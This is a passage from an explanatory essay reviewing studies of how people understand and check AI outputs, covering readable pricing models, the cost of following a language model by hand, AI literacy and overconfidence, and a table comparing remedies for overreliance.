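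Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In a later experiment, a note pointing out that the flat was unusual almost eliminated the difference. In another, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. It may therefore help to have people make their own estimate before they see a readable model.

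These results weaken the idea that a readable model protects whoever uses it, but much of Rudin's argument still holds. An inspector with time to study the formula could notice that it leaves out the number of bedrooms and have it corrected before anyone priced a flat. A borrower who was refused a loan could recalculate her score and find the wrong figure. Someone pricing a dozen flats in a row is much less likely to make either kind of check.

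Even a readable model must be short for people to follow it. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, 1,000 people worked out models' results by hand, and they made more mistakes as the number of steps increased. A fairly small language model with 10 billion parameters does roughly 20 billion multiplications and additions for each piece of a word it writes. Someone doing one calculation a second would need more than 600 years to produce that one piece.

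Shortening the calculation is not a realistic option for a chatbot. A lender's model starts from facts such as income, which mean something by themselves, but a language model starts from pieces of words whose meaning depends on the surrounding text. Programmers spent decades writing rules for language by hand, and the resulting systems were far less capable than today's chatbots. An institution can still use a chatbot without having it make decisions. A bank, for example, could let a chatbot answer questions about a loan but use a published scorecard to make the decision, provided somebody checks the facts the chatbot passes on.

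### Teaching people about AI

Teaching people about AI doesn't necessarily help them judge how well they are using it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the law school admission test with an AI's help. Participants scored 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by 4 points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

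The published version of the study covers two experiments with about 500 people, half of whom used AI. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers offered participants extra money for accurate self-assessment. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggested in HIIT's version of the announcement that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use these systems well.

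The link between AI knowledge and poor self-assessment is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a course on AI would make anyone's judgement worse. Confident people may be more likely to take an interest in AI. Still, the link suggests that technical knowledge is a weak safeguard against false confidence.

Experiments that try to teach people have had mixed or unclear results. Tao and colleagues describe a writing course that taught students how to work with AI and had them record why they accepted or rejected its suggestions. The students wrote more fluently and rated their own critical thinking more highly. But the course changed several things at once, and a higher self-rating could be false confidence.

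In an experiment with 704 participants, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to make people reflect on their own thinking. The feedback led people to hand less work to an AI, but it did not clearly improve their predictions of their own scores on a six-question final test. On average, every group underestimated its score by half a question to one question. So people who use AI don't always overrate themselves, and it may matter whether they are predicting a test or looking back on one.

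Medicine offers another reason not to rely on lessons alone. Doctors who know about overconfidence can still fail to think of it while diagnosing a patient. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which checklists and similar devices used during diagnosis improved doctors' accuracy more than teaching them about common reasoning errors.

Practice with immediate feedback may work better than lectures, since participants in Chromik and colleagues' study became less sure of themselves once they saw their results. A course could have people judge a chatbot's answers in their own field, then show them which answers were wrong. Teaching them to spot errors would be harder than making them less confident.

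### What each remedy improved

The table compares how the remedies affect people's sense of understanding, their tested understanding and their ability to catch errors. It omits two-sided explanations and links to sources because the evidence on them is mainly about which answers people accept.

| Remedy | Felt understanding | Tested understanding | Catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing first, waiting or asking for the answer | Not measured | Not measured | Better, but no gain over all decisions |
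| Disclaimers, highlighting or hidden answers | Not measured | Not measured | Less bad advice followed, but often less good advice too |
| Written reasons | Not measured | Not measured | Much better among students who knew the subject |
| Range counterfactuals | Not measured | No clear gain in predicting the AI | Not tested; people relied on the AI more |
| A chatbot that points out an explanation's limits | No clear change in how easy explanations seemed | Better at reading explanations; predicting the model in new cases not tested | Not tested |
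| A readable model | Not measured directly | Better with two factors | Worse for one large error, unless a note flagged the unusual case |
| Knowledge of AI | More confidence in one's own performance | Less accurate self-assessment; predicting the AI not tested | Not tested |

None of these experiments measured all three outcomes directly, so it is hard to say whether a remedy makes people's confidence match their knowledge. For example, written reasons helped students reject bad suggestions but may have left them overconfident about the flawed ones they still accepted. Nor can one outcome be inferred from another. In the flat-price experiments, the formula made people better at predicting the model's output but worse at correcting its errors.
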